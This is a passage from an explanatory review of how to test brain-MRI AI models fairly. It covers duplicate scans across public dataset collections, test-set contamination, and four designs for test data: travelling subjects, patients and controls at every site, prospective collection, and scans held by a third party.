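The number of cohorts is a fair measure of the evidence only if the cohorts share no scans. Public datasets often do share scans, because researchers merge and relabel old datasets and release them under new names. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes multi-centre cohorts from dataset collections.

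A multi-centre cohort follows one protocol that sets out who can take part and how the study will work. PI-CAI, for example, contains about 1,500 MRI scans from four centres. A dataset collection combines existing datasets, mainly to supply enough images for training. FOMO300k, for example, contains about 300,000 brain MRI scans from 37 datasets.

Cohort planners can ensure that every centre contributes both patients and healthy people. A collection of existing datasets inherits each one's recruitment rules, labels and prevalence. Kirchhoff and colleagues caution against replacing cohorts with collections when measuring robustness, because data that look varied may be neither independent nor controlled.

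### Finding copies of a scan

A computer can find exact copies of a file by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But converting a scan to another format, or changing one line of its description, produces a completely different checksum. Kirchhoff and colleagues instead used perceptual hashing, which produces similar codes for scans that look alike.

1. Shrink the scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points.
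2. Find the median brightness of these 4,096 points.
3. Write 1 for each point brighter than the median and 0 for each darker one. The resulting string of 4,096 digits is the scan's hash.
4. Use a search index to find the scans with the most similar hashes. This avoids comparing all 160 billion possible pairs.
5. Count the digits in which two hashes differ, and treat the scans as duplicates if there are at most 100 (2.4%).

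Suppose a scan had only four points, with brightness 2, 5, 8 and 9. The median is 6.5, so the hash is 0011. Doubling the brightness of every point also doubles the median, so the hash stays the same. But flipping the scan left to right gives 1100, which differs in every digit, so the method would miss this copy.

Kirchhoff and colleagues collected 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. The standard method found 56,051 duplicate pairs, including 44,727 with identical hashes. Tracing overlaps by hand and adapting the method to particular datasets revealed another 62,436, so the standard method had missed more than half of the 118,487 known pairs.

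Deleting the surplus copies removed 40,635 scans, or 7.2% of the total. Pairs outnumber surplus copies because a scan that appears in six datasets forms 15 pairs but has only five surplus copies.

The researchers also checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each a scan and its closest match. Of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged, 989 were duplicates. Of the 4,000 it had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. The method's flags are therefore reliable, but pairs it doesn't flag may still be duplicates. These figures can't be used to estimate how many duplicates remain in the whole collection, because the researchers sampled pairs according to the distance between their hashes.

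Matches can also mislead when two datasets went through the same processing. Luu and Tuchinov compared the scans' features to find people who appeared in more than one of their 17 datasets. The only matches were between parts of one tumour-imaging competition, which shared a processing grid but not patients.

Perceptual hashing is not designed to match different scans of the same person, who may have taken part in two studies. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) suggests that image similarity measures can. They perfectly identified which scans belonged to the same person in two studies, one of 30 women and one of 21 young men. For nine adults scanned at two sites on machines from different manufacturers, the AUC was above 0.986. Matching is harder in large collections. A collection of 300,000 scans contains about 45 billion pairs, so an error rate of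 one in a million would produce about 45,000 false matches.

### How an external test becomes an internal one

The liver scans in the LiTS dataset also circulate under the name MSD03. CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K contain the same scans, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those datasets. A developer who trained a model on AbdomenAtlas and tested it on LiTS could reasonably mistake the test for an external one because the names are different.

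Such links are common. Kirchhoff and colleagues had 253 datasets after counting the 782 from OpenNeuro, a public repository, as one. They found that 136 of the 253 shared scans with at least one other, and that 107 belonged to a single linked group. To keep a test external, researchers have to leave out every dataset that shares sources with the test data.

The reused scans themselves may have little effect on the score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, 50 of which were also in the training data with their labels. If the model correctly classifies 98% of those 50 and 70% of the others, its accuracy is 71.4% instead of 70%.

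The larger problem is that the other 950 scans may come from the same hospital as the 50. The model could then have learned the characteristics of that hospital's scanner and how common the disease is there. Deleting the 50 copies removes the effect of memorised scans on the measured accuracy, but it doesn't make the hospital new to the model. Even one reused scan is therefore a reason to trace where both datasets came from.

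A foundation model pretrained on the scans without diagnoses could not have learned the link between hospital and disease during pretraining. But its training data would have already included images from that scanner, so the test would not show how well the model performs on a new one.

As pretraining collections grow, brain imaging is running short of public test sets that models have not already seen. OpenMind has about 114,000 MRI images from 800 datasets, and FOMO300k is nearly three times as large. No dataset in a collection can serve as a fully external test for a model pretrained on that collection. Developers may not know which datasets to avoid. Luu and Tuchinov, for example, could check only for known or likely overlaps, because the pretraining data of the models they tested are not fully documented.

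Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that every collection come with a standard, machine-readable provenance record that lists the source datasets, how much of each the collection reuses, what its makers changed and how they handled duplicates. The researchers have also published about 526,000 hashes that others can compare with their own scans. Better records will help developers find the independent data in a collection, but if a study recruited only healthy people, its data will still include no patients.

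### Four ways to collect better test data

The table compares four designs against the conditions for a good test. It uses the amended version of the third condition, which is that a model that relies on the shortcut should fail.

| Design | Clear distribution shift | Well-defined intended solution | Would a model that uses the shortcut fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people on several scanners | Yes, in the scanner alone | Yes, the answer should stay the same | Yes if the cue comes from the scanner, no if it comes from recruitment |
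| Patients and controls at every site | Yes, if site predicted the diagnosis in training | Only as reliable as the diagnoses | Yes if the cue is the site, no if the cue accompanies the disease everywhere |
| Scans collected after training | Only if the hospital is new or something there has changed | Only as reliable as the diagnoses | Only if the cue's link with the disease has changed |
| Scans kept by a third party | Depends on whose scans they are | Only as reliable as the diagnoses | Depends on how the third party chose the scans |

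### The same people on several scanners

In a travelling-subject study, the same people are scanned at several sites, so any consistent difference between the sites must come from the equipment or how staff used it, not from who was scanned. The ABIDE scans in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* include no one scanned at more than one site, so Rahbar could adjust only for recorded differences between people.

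Suppose healthy volunteers average 10 on some brain measurement at hospital A and 7 at hospital B. A group of travellers, scanned at both hospitals, averages 9 at A and 8 at B. The scanners account for one point of the three-point difference between the volunteers, and the other two arise because the hospitals recruited different people. This assumes that a scanner shifts everyone's measurement by the same amount.

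In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to brain activity. Nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 travelled to 12 sites in Japan for a total of 411 scanning sessions. The researchers combined these data with scans of patients and healthy people from a study that included nine of the same sites.

They divided the brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave 35,778 connections per person, about a third of which differed significantly between the nine sites. They then fitted a model to both datasets at once:

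connection = overall average + scanner effect + recruitment effect + disorder effect + personal effect + noise.

The recruitment and disorder effects apply only to the larger study, and the personal effects only to the travellers. Because the travellers were the same people at every site, the scanner effects can be estimated from their scans, which makes it possible to estimate the recruitment effects from the larger study. The table shows each effect's standard deviation across all the connections, a measure of its typical size.

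| Effect | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Scanner | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Recruitment of healthy people | 0.027 |
| Recruitment of patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Recruitment of patients with depression | 0.021 |

The scanner typically changed a connection more than any of the three disorders did, and recruitment effects were not much smaller than disorder effects. All these figures include some estimation error, which inflates effects estimated from few people, such as the schizophrenia effect (48 patients). All 49 people with autism came from one site, so Yamashita and colleagues could not separate the effect of autism from that of how the site recruited its patients.

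Scanner effects also somewhat resembled disorder effects. The correlation between their patterns averaged only 0.13, but it reached 0.31 for depression and the scanner at one university, so a model could mistake part of that scanner's effect for a sign of depression.

A model in which each site draws from its own subpopulation fitted the recruitment effects better than one in which all sites draw at random from the same population. If sites do recruit from different subpopulations, scanning more people at the same few sites will not make the sample representative. But the evidence comes from only six sites, and the first model's advantage in predicting a left-out site was barely significant (p = 0.047).

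Removing the estimated scanner effects reduced this source of bias by 29%. This correction can be made only for scanners that the travellers visited. Warrington and colleagues' study of 20 travellers used a stricter comparison, because some of the travellers also had repeat scans on one machine. According to *Proceedings for the Inaugural Meeting of the International Society for Tractography* (2026), harmonisation reduced the differences between scanners in measurements of water diffusion, but they remained larger than the differences between repeat scans.

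### Using travellers to test a model

Travellers, people scanned on more than one scanner, make it possible to test a model without knowing the right diagnosis. If a person's visits are close together, the model's answer should not depend on the scanner, whatever the person's true condition. This avoids much of the uncertainty about labels that makes other brain-imaging tests hard to interpret.

The test can also distinguish a shortcut from a general sensitivity to scanners. Suppose a dementia model was trained on data from 12 hospitals where dementia prevalence varied. If the model uses the scanner as a shortcut, travellers should score highest on scanners from the hospitals with the highest prevalence, a pattern there is no reason to expect if it is merely sensitive to scanners. Designers can check by comparing the travellers' average score on each scanner with the prevalence at that scanner's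 hospital. With 12 scanners, a rank correlation above about 0.59 would be significant at the 5% level.

Navarro-González and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Scanner Reliability of Brain MRI Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested foundation models on scans of the same 20 people taken on eight scanners. According to Luu and Tuchinov, networks trained with information about anatomy or age were robust to the change of scanner, but self-supervised networks such as BrainIAC, which learn from images without those labels, were not. The result concerns the models' features, so it doesn't show how often a diagnosis would change.

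Differences between finished models can be just as large. *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* compared three public models that estimate brain age. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Between a GE scanner and two Siemens scanners, the correlation was only 0.63 and 0.61 for DeepBrainNet, but above 0.93 for brainageR. Repeat scans on one machine would not have revealed this problem, because there the correlation was above 0.94 for all three models.

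A model can give the same wrong answer on every scanner. *CATNUS* (2025) presents a program that outlines parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The paper used travelling subjects to measure how much the program's volumes for those parts varied between scanners. The travellers' scans had no expert-drawn outlines, so this test could not check whether the volumes were correct. Designers therefore also need a test with reliable labels.

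Most travellers are also young and healthy, because travelling to many scanners is a lot to ask of a patient. Healthy travellers can reveal false alarms but not missed disease. A scanner may affect an older, shrunken brain differently from a young one. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* was preparation for research on patients who had been hospitalised with COVID-19, but its eight travellers were considerably younger than the expected patients.

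Some patients do take part, though rarely many. *Relevance Vector Machines for harmonization of MRI brain volumes using image descriptors* (2019) used data from ten people with multiple sclerosis, each scanned twice on each of three machines. The researchers excluded one patient because they thought the patient's very enlarged ventricles made the measurements unreliable. A test for clinical use should include such patients, since a hospital would still have to scan them.

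Small groups also limit precision. With nine travellers, the 95% margin of error for the average difference between two scanners is 0.77 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, and with 20 it is 0.47 times. Scanning one person repeatedly reduces random noise but doesn't show how the scanner affects other people's images.

### Patients and controls at every site

Scanning the same people at several sites can't expose a shortcut that comes from recruitment, because their age, sex and medical history stay the same from site to site. A study can test for such shortcuts by recruiting both patients and healthy controls at every site, in the same proportions.

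*Relationships between Head Circumference, Brain Volume and Cognition in Children* comes close to this. It compared children exposed to alcohol before birth with controls at four Canadian universities, using the same general type of anatomical scan.

| Site | Scanner | Exposed children | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 3-tesla Philips | 12 | 16 |
| Alberta | 1.5-tesla Siemens | 100 | 106 |
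| Manitoba | 3-tesla Siemens | 9 | 8 |
| Queen's | 3-tesla Siemens | 23 | 15 |

A rule that ranked these children only by the share of exposed children at their site would have an AUC of 0.54. In Yamashita and colleagues' data, a similar rule for separating people with autism from healthy people would have an AUC of 0.96, because all the people with autism came from a single site out of nine.

The Canadian researchers also flew eight adults to all four sites for two scans at each, with an average of 102 days between a traveller's first and last scan. These 64 scans provide a separate check on the scanners. Combining the two designs helps identify why a model fails. If its predictions for the same traveller change between scanners, the equipment is at least part of the problem. If they don't, but the model still does worse on one site's patients, the cause is more likely to be recruitment,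 severity or labels.

Every site has both exposed children and controls, so any one of them could serve as the left-out test set. Researchers could also build a reversed test by selecting cases. But the sites differ greatly in size. Alberta supplied 71% of the children, while Manitoba had only nine exposed children, so a sensitivity of 0.80 measured on them would have a margin of error of about 0.26. A study for testing models should set a minimum number of patients for each site as well as a ratio.

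Recruiting patients and controls at the same site doesn't make them comparable. If patients come from a clinic and controls are university students, age will predict the diagnosis at every site. Controls should therefore come from the same area and age range as the patients, preferably through the same clinic. Even then, cues caused by the disease itself, such as blur from a tremor, will remain.

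### Scans collected after training

In a prospective test, developers freeze the model and then collect new scans. The test images did not exist during training, so they can't have been in the training data, even under another name. If the developers adjust the model after seeing the results, they have to start a new test.

However, a patient scanned both before and after the freeze would appear in both datasets, and the two scans may look very similar. Designers need to exclude returning patients or report results for them separately.

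*Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* reports a prospective test of NeuroVFM in the University of Michigan's health system. NeuroVFM is one of the foundation models in Mielcarz and colleagues' study of artefacts. For each diagnosis, the researchers compared the AUC on scans from one manufacturer's scanners, or at one magnetic field strength, with the AUC on the whole test set. They had decided in advance to treat a difference as immaterial if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely within 0.05 of zero.

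This rule is better than looking only for significant differences, because a small group can't pass merely by having a wide interval. Most diagnoses stayed within the limit, but MRI performance was lower at one of the three busiest sites. However, each group is compared with a whole test set that includes it. If most scans come from one manufacturer, its results will be close to the overall results even when the model does badly on scans from other manufacturers. Comparing the manufacturers directly would avoid this problem.

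A prospective test at the hospital that supplied the training data may involve little distribution shift. The same departments will probably use the same scanners for the same kinds of patients, so a shortcut that worked in training will still work. To expose the shortcut, developers need to collect scans at a new hospital or wait for a relevant change, such as a new scanner in the department that sees the most patients with the disease.

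A hospital that scans 5,000 people a year, 1% of whom have the disease, would need almost five years to find the 246 patients with the disease required to estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 with a margin of error of 0.05. Using several hospitals could shorten this time and would also show how much the results vary between sites.

### Scans that a third party keeps

A prospective set loses its main advantage once researchers publish it, because later models can train on it. An independent organisation can prevent this by keeping the scans and running the models itself. Hospitals can also keep their own scans and report only the results. The test of brain-tumour programs at 32 institutions worked this way, which let it cover far more hospitals than most external tests do.

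Competitions also let an independent group run the evaluation. CREATIS-MYRIAD (2026), a French research team, describes FOMO25 and its 2026 successor, competitions for foundation models of brain MRI. The new edition provides 306,207 scans for pretraining and seven tasks that evaluate models in realistic clinical settings. If entrants use only the scans provided, the organisers know exactly what to keep out of the test. CREATIS-MYRIAD notes that few teams took part in FOMO25 and that their methods differed widely, so it is hard to tell why one model outperformed another. Differences in engineering can also affect the ranking.

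Developers can learn about private scans from repeated scores. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 0.80, are tested on 200 patients, and make mistakes independently of each other. The best score will average about 0.85, although no version is better than the others. Real versions share many mistakes, so the best score would usually be inflated by less. The organisation can limit the number of attempts and use a fresh set of patients for the final result.

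Keeping the scans private also makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers can't look for wrong labels or work out which cue caused a failure, the way Borji did by drawing boxes on ObjectNet's photographs. The organisation should therefore publish how it recruited patients and made diagnoses, and report results for each site, scanner and combination of suspected cue and label. It can also release a few example scans that it won't use for scoring.

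The organisation can compare hashes of its private scans with the hashes that Kirchhoff and colleagues published, without showing the scans to anyone. This would find close copies in the public datasets they searched but not in a hospital's own archive, so the organisation also has to ask developers which hospitals supplied their training data.
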